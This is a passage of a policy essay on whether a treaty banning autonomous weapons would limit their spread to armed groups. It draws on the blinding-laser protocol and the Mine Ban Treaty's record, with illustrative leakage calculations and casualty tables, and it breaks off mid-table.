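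Defenders of a ban answer the fear of swarms more directly by arguing that defensive technology would stay legal. Russell argued that a machine which attacks only other machines is not a lethal weapon, so the treaty then under discussion would leave countries free to develop it. A state that obeyed such a ban could still own a swarm to shoot down other swarms. Russell also called it "absurd" to think that armed groups with small numbers of home-made drones could defeat a military superpower. He is right, but terrorists can kill many people without defeating a superpower. Autonomous weapons that hunt people would do little to protect a city from that kind of attack, but drone defences might.

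Simpson anticipated part of this. He thought it "a matter of detail" whether a program looks for machines or for people, and concluded that there is no relevant distinction between offensive and defensive robots. If he is right, states that obey a ban are safer than he feared, because they could legally build most of what they need and change the software if a rival broke the treaty. But every other state could do the same, so each would see its neighbours' defensive swarms as a possible attack force, and a ban that anyone could abandon with a software update would be hard to trust. His point is therefore a better reason to distrust a treaty than to think it would leave its members defenceless.

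A ban would still put a state that obeyed it at some disadvantage in a war against another army. Its soldiers could legally use drones with pixel locking, but they could not send out more drones than they had people to choose targets for, while an enemy that cheated on a large scale could. This might be serious for a small country facing a larger one. Zanders observed that states that feel their survival is at stake are the least likely to accept limits on their weapons, and that treaties commonly include withdrawal clauses for this reason.

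The self-defence argument still applies to rival armies but largely fails for terrorists. The basement argument holds for attacks that need only a few weapons, such as an assassination, and the ban's defenders have no good answer to it there. For killings that need thousands of weapons, Aum made only one rifle, which suggests that building at home is a poor substitute for buying from a factory, unless the software and drones sold to civilians make the home-made version just as good.

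## Stigma and smaller production as a reply

Russell concedes much of the basement objection. Colleagues who work on drones told him they could build, as a class project, a machine that finds and kills one person. In Breaking Defense's account of his case, no spy agency or international body can stop everyone who wants to make a few. But he thinks a treaty can prevent mass production, because countries and companies could no longer produce swarms openly, and inspectors could detect hidden attempts. The inspectors might be modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without a treaty, he said, legal factories could make swarms as easy to obtain as assault rifles. Russell worked for more than a decade on verification for the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

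Walsh puts more weight on stigma, a shared judgement that a weapon is unacceptable. In *Why we should ban killer robots* (2015), he hoped that enough stigma would keep arms companies away from the technology. He thought even a partly effective ban would probably be worth having, and gave the landmine treaty as an example. Landmines still exist, but states have destroyed 40 million of them. In *It's not too late to save the world from killer robots* (Gulf News, 2018), he described how stigma would work. Governments would agree that machines must not decide who dies. Arms companies would then turn to other products, which are more profitable and won't put them on a UN blacklist. The weapons would become hard to buy, and people would hesitate before using them.

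### How each mechanism would work

Russell's reply is mainly about how many weapons states make. If states make fewer autonomous weapons, fewer can leak to armed groups, and the weapons may also stay more expensive, to the extent that military orders bring the price down. Stigma works when firms refuse to make the weapons, engineers refuse to design them, investors refuse to finance them, and states refuse to give them to armed groups they sponsor. It can affect governments that never signed the treaty and reduce leakage even from states with large stockpiles.

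If a ban worked by reducing production, armed groups would have fewer recently made weapons and pay more for them. Investigators could check this by tracing when captured weapons were made, because old stocks can circulate for years after factories close.

Stigma is harder to demonstrate, because the evidence has to show people giving up something they wanted and were free to have. Good evidence would be a company turning down a paying customer, or a sponsor withholding weapons it has from an ally. A company not making a weapon that nobody has ordered isn't evidence either way.

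Walsh's best example concerns engineers. In 2018 KAIST, a leading technical university in South Korea, opened an AI weapons laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries declared a boycott, and KAIST's president soon promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons. Walsh called this "an overnight success". But a university depends on foreign colleagues much more than an arms company does. Hanwha was still in the weapons business a decade after Norway's sovereign wealth fund put it on its ethical blacklist.

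Arms companies have also made promises. Russell recalled in Issues in Science and Technology that Roger Carr, the chairman of BAE Systems, told the World Economic Forum in 2016 that delegating killing decisions to machines was "fundamentally wrong" and pledged that his company would never allow it. Two years later Walsh still described BAE's Taranis drone as a prototype of a future with autonomous weapons. The company gave up little by making this pledge unless a government was asking for such a weapon. Since then the market has moved toward autonomy. Ukrainian makers have advertised AI guidance, and the Pentagon has listed target recognition among the features that might help a drone win an order.

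Disapproval also seems weakest among the governments whose factories matter most. Most countries at the November 2026 talks in Geneva supported work towards a treaty, but activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### A worked example of leakage

How much a smaller output would help depends on what armed groups can do for themselves. Let Q be the number of autonomous weapons that states make over some period, L the share that leaks to armed groups, and H the number that the groups build themselves. The total that armed groups obtain, W, is then:

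W = Q × L + H

Suppose that without a ban states make 1,000,000 autonomous weapons, 1 per cent of them leak to armed groups, and the groups build another 2,000 themselves. The groups then have 12,000 weapons. Now suppose a ban cuts state output to 50,000, the same share leaks, and the groups respond by building 5,000. They get 500 weapons from states and have 5,500 in total. That is a fall of 54 per cent, even though the ban has not stopped anyone from building weapons at home and self-building has more than doubled.

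Now suppose the groups are better engineers, who build 10,000 weapons without a ban and 18,000 with one. Their total falls by only 7.5 per cent, from 20,000 to 18,500. The ban has the same effect on factories as before and removes 9,500 leaked weapons, but these groups replace 8,000 of them, while the weaker groups could replace only 3,000. If self-building rose by more than 9,500, the ban would leave armed groups with more weapons than they would have had without it.

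| Case | State output | Leakage | Self-built | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker groups, no ban | 1,000,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Weaker groups, ban | 50,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Stronger groups, no ban | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Stronger groups, ban | 50,000 | 1% | 18,000 | 18,500 |
| Weaker groups, ban, generous sponsor | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Weaker groups, no cut in output, sponsors refuse | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

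All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The Azawad Liberation Front, which could manage only a handful of drone strikes in its biggest offensive, looks more like the weaker groups. Better civilian software would make such groups more like the stronger ones, so the same treaty would probably achieve less in 2036 than in 2026.

The last two rows drop the assumption, which favours Russell, that leakage is a fixed share of output. This may be roughly true of theft, but a sponsor decides how many weapons its ally needs and sends them. In the fifth row, a government that kept some of the 50,000 weapons gives them away freely, and the ban reduces the total by only 17 per cent. In the sixth row, production never slows but sponsors mostly refuse to supply armed groups, and the total falls by 42 per cent. If sponsors are the main source of weapons for large-scale killing, as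 the evidence from Sudan suggests, their willingness to refuse matters about as much as the number of weapons made.

### Blinding lasers

Walsh's example of stigma was the ban on blinding lasers. In 2015 he wrote that no arms company would sell them.

These lasers are designed to damage the retina permanently. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that they came close to production. A Chinese state company, Norinco, was marketing the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser weighing nearly 73 pounds that could, according to its fact sheet, injure eyes two to three kilometres away. On 31 August 1995 the United States approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. States adopted a ban as a protocol to the CCW on 13 October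 1995. According to Montalvan's *China -outlaws of the sea* (2023), 109 countries had accepted it by 2018.

Campaigners had made nearly the same forecast about blinding lasers as the 2015 letter made about autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with a Harvard law clinic a few months after the letter, the Red Cross told the 1995 conference that the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would spread quickly to terrorists and criminals. At an earlier Red Cross meeting, experts had predicted that rich countries would keep the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch thinks these forecasts helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had the lasers. Russell made the same appeal to self-interest in Geneva in 2015.

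The price forecast was far from true in 1995. The American laser was expected to cost $85,000 to $100,000, about 200 times the average Kalashnikov price in Killicoat's data. Delegates had no proof that the price would fall, but they acted anyway, which is encouraging for the signatories of the 2015 letter.

The ban on blinding lasers is less encouraging because armies gave up so little. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield laser weapons without fully fielding one. The rifle-mounted laser weighed 42 pounds, smoke and dust weakened such beams, and a gunner could not easily tell whether he had hit anyone. Perry found little support for the weapons among senior officers, and one of his officials, Jan Lodal, said that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for the ban, had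 a motive to play down the weapon's usefulness, but this judgement came from the Pentagon. Some soldiers did want lasers. The US Army had planned to buy about 2,500, and the Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among 29 needs for close combat.

The ban is also narrow. It covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision" (quoted in Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons*), meaning eyes without binoculars or a gunsight. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, even if these incidentally blind someone. They may also use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily.

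In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the law professor Crootof (2015) argued that the ban on blinding lasers succeeded because conditions favoured it. She combined her own historical study of weapons bans with another scholar's and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, the weapon is ineffective, something else can do the same job, armies have not yet adopted it, the ban is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations. She found that only one of the twelve, an active campaign by civil society, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. She thought these weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states failed to ban, than with blinding lasers.

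Human Rights Watch had already conceded that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare" and that autonomous weapons might revolutionise it. It argued that this makes a ban more urgent. That is a fair reason to want a ban, but armies are most reluctant to give up the weapons that matter most to them, so it is also a reason to expect more resistance and cheating.

The ban's record since 1995 is good on use and more doubtful on production. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no signatory had violated it and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Her second claim is disputable for the years before the ban, because FAS, an American science and security group, says Iraqi lasers injured more than 4,000 Iranian soldiers in the 1980s. If that is even partly true, the ban's record is more impressive, because some armies had been willing to aim lasers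 at soldiers' eyes.

Walsh's statement that no company would sell such a laser is too strong. *China's Laser Guns*, in The National Interest, reports that Norinco made 22 ZM-87s and apparently sold several abroad. In 2003 lasers seem to have illuminated two American helicopters near the border between the Koreas, hurting nobody, and US intelligence officials suspected that North Korea had acquired ZM-87s (UPI 2003). In December 2015, two months after Walsh's article, the Chinese army's newspaper announced that soldiers had laser guns, according to Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns*. A list of Chinese laser weapons from the Singaporean international studies school RSIS (2018) includes two with "blinding laser weapon" in their names. Rick Fisher, a specialist on Chinese arms, told the Washington Free Beacon that China might be trying to sell its laser guns abroad. The American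 military had no plans for similar rifles.

Their stated purpose is to knock out the optics of drones and armoured vehicles, which the protocol allows. People also still point lasers at each other in ways the protocol was not written to stop. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that in November 2025 the crew of the Russian ship Yantar aimed lasers at British pilots tracking it. American pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes on aircraft in 2025, according to AVweb's *Laser Targets 737 at 34,000 Feet Over Wisconsin*.

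Few blinding lasers were ever made, probably because armies don't order many weapons that they are not allowed to use and never valued much. Low production is therefore probably not a separate explanation for the weapons' absence from battlefields. The protocol, as Crootof describes it, forbids states to use or transfer them, though Human Rights Watch had asked for a ban on production too. Human Rights Watch itself says only that stigma "may have contributed" to their absence, including from states outside the protocol. Blinding lasers show that a ban can last for decades when armies lose little by it, but they are weak evidence that stigma would hold back a weapon that armies want by the million.

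### Telling an autonomous drone from a piloted one

The ban on blinding lasers has lasted without inspectors. Human Rights Watch wanted the protocol to include a verification scheme, but states left the question to a later review conference. The lack of inspectors did little harm because few armies had a strong reason to cheat. An army that could secretly replace its drone pilots with software would have a much stronger reason.

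Russell's model, the inspection of chemical plants, works because nerve agents and their ingredients, like uranium, are physical substances that inspectors can sample and weigh. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that inspectors can check nuclear agreements without seeing much valuable research, whereas AI treaties may require some access to source code, for which nuclear practice offers no obvious model. Armies would have good reason to refuse such access, since anyone who knows how a weapon recognises its targets can learn how to fool it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that efforts to detect the misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. But a piloted drone can have the same hardware as an autonomous one, since it may already carry a camera and a small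 computer for pixel locking.

Inspectors who saw the code would still need a way to tell whether the weapon was banned. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that there is no universally accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and that specialists treat autonomy as a spectrum. The common definition depends on what a weapon "can" do. A treaty that applied this literally might ban a drone with target recognition even if a soldier approved every strike. If the treaty covered only what the drone does in use, inspecting the factory would not show whether the drone was legal.

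Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that "human-in-the-loop", the phrase armies use to reassure the public, increasingly means that somebody presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. They want governments and manufacturers to disclose how autonomous their weapons are, and they want international standards for how much autonomy is allowed. They also argue that restricting AI hardware and software to stop the weapons from spreading is futile.

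Battlefield evidence has not settled these questions either. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu drones that had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell treats this as an autonomous attack and notes that Libya was under a complete UN arms embargo at the time. But experts still know of no confirmed autonomous attack on people. Activists told AP that drones able to strike independently had already been used in combat in a few places.

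Inspectors could identify some autonomous drones by sight, because a drone with neither a radio link nor a cable can't be piloted. Russell's worst case, a shipping container that releases a million tiny weapons at once, would also be hard to pass off as a piloted system, because nobody has a million pilots ready to fly them. But large numbers alone don't prove that drones are autonomous, since Ukraine's pilots can fly millions of FPV drones a year by using them one after another. A government could hide autonomous weapons among such drones if it gave the autonomous ones radio receivers.

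This difficulty also affects the leakage example. Suppose armies obey the ban and make 950,000 piloted drones in place of the missing autonomous weapons. If 1 per cent of these leak, armed groups get 9,500 piloted drones. If they can install targeting software on half of them, they gain 4,750 autonomous weapons, and their total under the ban rises from 5,500 to 10,250. The ban then reduces the groups' autonomous weapons by 15 per cent instead of 54 per cent, even though no state has cheated. Preventing this would require keeping good targeting software away from the groups, which factory inspections can't do.

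Stigma also depends on knowing whom to blame. Walsh himself warned in 2018 that victims would find it very hard to tell who had sent an autonomous weapon, because opening up a captured one would reveal only a commercial computer chip. A sponsor accused of supplying autonomous weapons could exploit this uncertainty by replying that it had sent piloted drones and that the armed group had changed the software.

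## The landmine precedent

States have made antipersonnel mines by the million and armed groups already use them, neither of which is true of blinding lasers. In 2015, Walsh cited the treaty that bans these mines. It is now old enough to test both parts of his and Russell's reply, that a ban would lower production and that it would stigmatize the weapons.

### Why mines are the closest test

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive device that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near. *Anti personnel landmines*, a teaching text on arms control, says the simplest models cost as little as three dollars and attributes their wide use by armed groups to this low price and a simple design. More than 50 states have made them. Once armies could also scatter them from the air, mines became cheap, mass-produced and available to almost any armed group, which is roughly what the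 signatories of the 2015 letter feared would happen with autonomous weapons.

Mines also attack without a human decision at the moment of attack. A soldier chooses where to lay the mine, and the victim sets it off, perhaps decades later. An ordinary mine can't search for anyone or tell a soldier from a child, so it is far cruder than the quadcopter in the letter. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, describes a newer Russian mine, the POM-3, which senses footsteps through the ground. In 2015 its designers said it would compare the footsteps with stored patterns to distinguish combatants from civilians. Russia has used the mine in Ukraine, but nobody has shown that it can make that distinction. If it could, it would choose its victims by matching them to a description, as the quadcopter does.

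### What the treaty forbids

The Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997, took effect in March 1999. Its members may never use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and those that can afford it must help survivors. They may keep some mines for training, and 62 do. They must also make the banned acts crimes under national law, but more than 50 have not passed adequate laws.

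The treaty's definition depends on whether an operator or the victim sets the device off. A Claymore, a mine that sprays fragments in one direction, is lawful if a soldier fires it by command and illegal if the soldier attaches a tripwire. The treaty also covers improvised mines, which are home-made devices that a person can set off by stepping on them, whoever built them. The treaty thus separates attacks that an operator triggers from attacks that a sensor triggers, much as a ban on autonomous weapons would. An inspector who found a crate of Claymores could not tell from the mines alone whether they would be used legally, and an inspector who found a crate of drones would have the same difficulty.

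Members report on themselves each year, and the treaty has no standing inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons. Most of the checking is done by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. It has published the *Landmine Monitor* every year since 1999, using public information, and most of the figures below come from it. The campaign wants the treaty to succeed, but it also publishes plenty of bad news about it. Human Rights Watch often repeats the campaign's figures, but it helped to found the campaign, so the two are not independent sources.

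### Factories and stockpiles

The campaign has confirmed that 51 states have produced mines. As of its 2025 report, as many as 40 had stopped. Thirty-six of those had joined the treaty, while Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States had not. These four are better evidence of stigma than the treaty's members, since no treaty obliged them to stop. However, an army may also stop ordering mines because it has enough of them.

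Such restraint can easily lapse, as it has in the United States. The campaign took the country off its list of landmine producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after President Trump lifted the ban on production, and removed it again after the Biden administration prohibited production in 2022. In 2025, Trump's second administration reversed earlier limits on using mines, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

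In 2025 another 12 states, all outside the treaty, were still producing mines or had not promised to stop. Of these, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be making or developing them. India's army reportedly received the first of 700,000 mines of a new type in 2021. South Korea's last known production was in 2011, when Hanwha Corporation made 4,000 mines. A newer South Korean company has since displayed a mine that artillery can scatter, and the government plans for mass production to start in 2030 or 2031.

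Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and still had about 260,000 mines in 2025. Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline and still had about 3.4 million. For the spread claim, this destruction is the treaty's most solid achievement, because nobody can steal, sell or give away a destroyed mine.

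The fall in stockpiles outside the treaty is much less certain. The campaign estimated that non-members held about 160 million mines in 1999 and that they may now hold fewer than 50 million. But nearly all of that difference comes from two announcements in 2014, which Human Rights Watch's *landmine stockpiles and their destruction* (2019) describes as gestures of goodwill. China said it had fewer than 5 million mines, although outsiders had long estimated 110 million. The United States said it had 3 million, down from more than 10 million. China's announcement accounts for about 105 million of the apparent fall of 110 million. The old estimate may have been wrong. China may also have counted containers that each hold many mines as single mines, but the campaign doesn't know whether it did. Several non-members, including China, Russia and the United States, do destroy old mines, but outsiders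 don't know how many.

### Exports

The treaty also has a good record on transfers of mines between states. The campaign says a de facto global ban on transfers has held since the mid-1990s, and attributes it to stigma. At least nine states outside the treaty, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, declared a formal halt to exports. From 1999 until late 2024, the campaign did not conclusively document any transfer of antipersonnel mines from one state to another.

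Killicoat's rifle data come from much the same period, and no such restraint applied to Kalashnikovs. States that were legally free to export mines mostly seem not to have done so, which is some evidence that stigma restrained them. The evidence is imperfect because exporters probably lost little money by giving up a weapon that sells for a few dollars, and secret gifts to armed groups are hard to detect. Iran says it stopped exporting mines in 1997, but a few years later deminers in Afghanistan found many hundreds of Iranian mines, stamped 1999 and 2000, on front lines that the Northern Alliance, a coalition fighting the Taliban, had abandoned. In January 2002 Israel seized more Iranian mines in a shipment off Gaza. In August 2025 an Iranian defence ministry website was advertising two types of mine for export.

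The Afghan case also shows why mines are fairly easy to police without inspectors. The date stamped on a captured mine can prove that a government broke its promise, while a copied targeting program may not carry any such mark.

The record on exports ended in November 2024, when the United States announced it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member that had asked for them. A second shipment followed in December. The announcements did not give types or quantities. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, but both governments went ahead.

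### Armed groups' pledges and home-made mines

The treaty is open only to states, so in 1998 campaigners founded Geneva Call to ask armed groups for similar promises. A group that signs its Deed of Commitment promises not to make, use or transfer mines and agrees to let Geneva Call check that it complies. Since 1997 at least 70 armed groups have pledged to stop using mines, 48 of them by signing the deed. Most of the others made declarations of their own. The campaign found no new pledges between January 2024 and October 2025.

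The total is a poor guide to how many groups are keeping a promise today, because groups split, disband or become part of a government. In Myanmar, eight ethnic armed groups agreed to stop planting mines when they signed a ceasefire in 2015, but the agreement appears to have lapsed after the 2021 coup. Colombia's peace accord with the FARC, its largest rebel army, included a commitment on mines, but the government attributed 708 of the 1,007 incidents of mine use it recorded in 2024 to FARC dissidents, who are outside the accord.

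Landmine use by armed groups has spread, while use by governments fell and then recovered. According to Global Issues, the campaign recorded probable use by 15 states in 1999 and by only two, Myanmar and Russia, in 2008–2009, when armed groups were using mines in at least seven countries. Counter-IED Report's *Strong global mine ban norm marred by improvised mines trend* notes that by 2018 only Myanmar's government was still laying mines. The 2025 edition lists 13 countries where armed groups had used mines since mid-2024, ten of them treaty members.

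Some groups get factory-made mines by capturing them. An incomplete survey of media reports found more than 60 cases between January 2022 and September 2025 in which Myanmar's resistance groups seized mines from the army, hundreds in all. This is the kind of leakage predicted in the 2015 letter, and it happened in one of the few countries still producing mines. Elsewhere, groups mostly build their own. The campaign lists recent production by armed groups in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen. Human Rights Watch observed in 2019 that fewer armed groups were able to obtain mines. States had cut the supply that could leak, but groups could still build mines themselves.

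The campaign counts casualties from improvised mines separately from those from factory-made antipersonnel mines. The totals include people hurt by unexploded shells and other remnants of war.

| Year | All casualties | Improvised mines | Factory-made antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,093 | 2,126 | 439 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 1,741 | 414 |
| 2022 | 4,709 | 1,517 | 628 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 2,071 | 833 |
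| 2024 | 6,279 | 2,077 | 1,540 |

In 2020 and 2021 improvised mines killed or injured more than four times as many people as factory-made ones. The gap had narrowed by 2024, because casualties from factory-made mines more than tripled while those from improvised mines stayed about the same. In 2025 improvised mines caused 1,530 casualties, still more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). The division between the two types is approximate, because mines of unknown type caused another 761 casualties in 2024 and a few of the devices that the campaign counts as improvised mines may respond only to vehicles.

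These figures show that home-made mines can do great harm under a ban, but not that they replaced factory-made ones. Showing replacement would require evidence that groups switched because factory-made mines had become scarce. Some of the heaviest users, such as JNIM in the Sahel, formed long after the treaty, when many insurgents already relied on home-made bombs. Nigeria, Mali and Burkina Faso all belong to the treaty, and home-made mines are the main cause of mine casualties in all three. Their membership has done little to protect villagers from armed groups that never agreed to the treaty.

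### Casualties since 1999

Between 1999 and 2024 the campaign recorded 165,724 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants, about 6,400 a year. The annual toll was close to its lowest in 2014, at 3,678. It rose to 7,093 in 2020, fell to 4,709 in 2022 and has risen every year since, reaching 6,929 in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls that the highest annual total since 2020. At least 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. Mines of all kinds caused 72 per cent of the casualties in 2024, so the totals are higher than the toll from the mines that the treaty bans.

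Annual casualties worldwide rose by 2,220 between 2022 and 2025, and Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, accounted for 2,114 of that increase. Casualties rose from 545 to 1,891 in Myanmar and from 834 to 1,602 in Syria. In the rest of the world they barely changed, from 3,330 to 3,436.

The causes differed between the two countries. In Myanmar the army and its opponents are both laying mines, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes one of the report's co-authors as saying that almost two-thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination. Syria's rise came after its war, when refugees went home following the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 and found their land full of explosives. The Myanmar figures reflect what happens where neither side accepts a ban. Since Syria's casualties mostly result from decisions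 that commanders made years earlier, they are little evidence of whether the treaty is restraining anyone now.

### Isolating the treaty's effect

Casualties can fall for reasons other than a ban, because soldiers stop laying mines when wars end and deminers remove mines already in the ground. Thirty-two treaty members have cleared all the mined areas they knew of, and in 2024 members reported freeing about 1,115 square kilometres and destroying at least 105,640 mines. They freed 80 per cent of that area through surveys showing that the land was safe. The treaty requires clearance, so it deserves some credit, but clearing old minefields would reduce casualties even if the treaty had not stopped any army from laying new ones. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearing charity MAG, reports that the amount of land freed fell in 2025.

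Better recording pushes the figures the other way and can hide a real fall in casualties. The possible error is large. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) gave 745 casualties for Myanmar, using only figures from the UN children's agency. Five months later, with more sources, the campaign counted 1,891. For Nigeria, the preliminary report gave 296, while the government reported 577, a figure that matches a UN database where a third of the incidents were airstrikes or artillery fire.

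The effect of joining the treaty is also hard to measure, because the states that join may be those that need mines least. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* (2018), Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues tried to separate the treaty's effect from this self-selection. They modelled the decisions of governments and armed groups together, using yearly data on mine use up to 2009 in countries where Geneva Call was active.

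In the model, a government first decides whether to sign the treaty. An armed group then decides whether to sign the deed, and if only the group signs, the government gets a second chance to sign. A government that still refuses loses reputation, because its enemy now looks more humane. Each party that signed then decides whether to comply. Let w be the military disadvantage of giving up mines and c the harm from being exposed as a cheat. A signatory does better by complying when c is greater than w.

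The order in which parties actually signed fits the idea that they watch each other. Armed groups were not just copying their governments. By 2009, 41 armed groups had signed the deed, and 33 of them were fighting governments that had not joined the treaty, including 17 in Somalia. In Iraq and Sudan, armed groups signed first and the government followed.

A simple comparison suggested that governments in the treaty were more likely to refrain from using mines, but that effect disappeared when the researchers took armed groups' decisions into account. The deed did restrain the armed groups that signed it, though this became visible only after the researchers allowed for which groups chose to sign. Peace Science Digest, which summarises the study, says the likely explanation for the result on governments is that those that had not been using mines were readier to sign and found it easier to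 comply. One Sudanese rebel army had likewise stopped using mines before it signed the deed.

This is the most careful test of the treaty, and its result for governments is discouraging, but it covers only part of what the treaty was meant to do. The study measured whether parties used mines, while the treaty's strongest record is on stockpiles and exports. Because the study compared members with non-members, it would also find no effect if the treaty stigmatized mines so much that governments outside it stopped laying them too. The number of governments using mines fell from 15 to one while most of the large military powers stayed outside the treaty, which is consistent with such a stigma but also with wars having ended.

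By the campaign's count, 94 members of the treaty have destroyed stocks of mines, while 67 say they never had any beyond those for training. Gleditsch and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in repeating a criticism that most signatories had no mines when they ratified it.

### The reversal since 2024

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. No member had left before. All five countries are close to Russia and cited the security situation in their region. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

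The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and that officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. The order would equal more than a quarter of all the mines treaty members have destroyed, and would give Poland the largest known stockpile after Russia's 26.5 million. Production could start at the end of 2026. Finland plans to begin making one million mines in 2028. Both countries were among the 40 that had given up production.

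The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* argues that countries are leaving the Mine Ban Treaty mainly to signal that they will do whatever it takes to deter an attack, and that their own civilians living near the minefields are the most likely to suffer. Poland's order for 15 million mines suggests that signalling is not its only aim.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Human Rights Watch considers Ukraine still fully bound by it. Human Rights Watch also says that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, some of which drones can drop.

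Much of that production seems to be small and scattered. In its April 2025 report to the other members, Ukraine stated that it did not produce antipersonnel mines. At the time, one Ukrainian group was raising money on social media to make 10,000 with 3D printers. Another, which says it takes requests directly from the military, has apparently been mass-producing them since at least January 2025. This information comes from posts seeking donations, so the scale is uncertain. Russian forces have converted commercial quadcopters to scatter mines around Kherson, and by Human Rights Watch's count these killed dozens of civilians and injured hundreds.

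The campaign also names the United States as a possible user of mines, based on evidence that American aircraft may have dropped antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines.

Until 2022, few members of the treaty expected to fight an invading army. The countries now leaving kept their promise for as long as they thought they could do without mines, and changed their minds when Russia, their neighbour, invaded Ukraine. In the model, c stayed about the same and w went up. Walsh's case for stigma depends on it restraining governments even when they are afraid, and it did not restrain these countries.

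### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The record on armed groups applies most directly to autonomous weapons. As fewer factory-made mines reached these groups, they built their own. Improvised mines need no software, motors or supply of batteries, so armed groups should find it harder to build their own autonomous weapons until good targeting software circulates. After that, building them may be easier than building mines, because software can be copied, while bomb-making has to be taught.

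Mines, unlike drones, have no civilian market, so production lines closed when armies stopped ordering them. This gave the treaty some value even when members left, because they had to rebuild production. Finland will need about two years after leaving the treaty to make its first new mine. Drone factories would stay open under a ban on autonomous weapons, so a government that left the ban could start producing the weapons as soon as its software was ready, possibly the day it left. Ukraine's 3D-printed mines suggest that general-purpose tools are starting to remove this difference.

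Mines have also mattered less to the major powers than autonomous drones probably will. Even so, China, India, Russia and the United States never joined the treaty. Their restraint was informal, and Russia and the United States abandoned parts of it when a war gave them a reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army loses 10 by giving up mines and 30 by being exposed as a cheat. It then does better to keep its promise if the chance of exposure is more than one in three. If it loses 25 by giving up autonomous weapons, the chance has to be more than five in six. Yet cheating with autonomous weapons would be harder to expose than cheating with mines, which stay in the ground as evidence against whoever laid them.

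A ban on autonomous weapons could have an advantage in timing over the Mine Ban Treaty, which came after decades of mass production. Governments and donors spent $1.07 billion on clearance and related work in 2024 alone, and 26 of the 32 member states with clearance deadlines have been clearing mines for 20 years or more. A ban that came before mass production would have no such stock to destroy or clear. Autonomous weapons also don't keep killing for decades as mines do, so if a ban did reduce their number, the number of victims should fall much sooner than it did with mines.

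But coming late also helped the mine ban. The six organisations that founded the campaign in 1992 worked in communities that mines had already devastated, and concern about those victims drove governments to adopt the treaty. Autonomous weapons have no confirmed victims yet, so campaigners have to stigmatise them on the basis of predicted harm. Campaigners did this with blinding lasers, which armies hardly wanted, but nobody has yet done it with a weapon that armies were ordering in large numbers.

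## What kind of rule the argument supports

Suppose the argument is right that armies will compete to build autonomous weapons, that the weapons will become cheap, and that armed groups will get them. The signatories of the 2015 letter concluded that governments should ban offensive autonomous weapons. Governments could instead ban only small autonomous weapons that kill people, let the major powers keep autonomous weapons if they don't pass them on, or control the sale of civilian drones.

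Each rule would block some of the ways an armed group can get an autonomous weapon and leave others open. The table assumes that states follow the rule.

| Rule | Gifts from a sponsor state | Black market and capture | Building from civilian parts | Copying software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on offensive autonomous weapons | Ends them | Leaves only defensive weapons to steal | Makes it a crime, but parts stay on sale | Leaves fewer military programs to leak |
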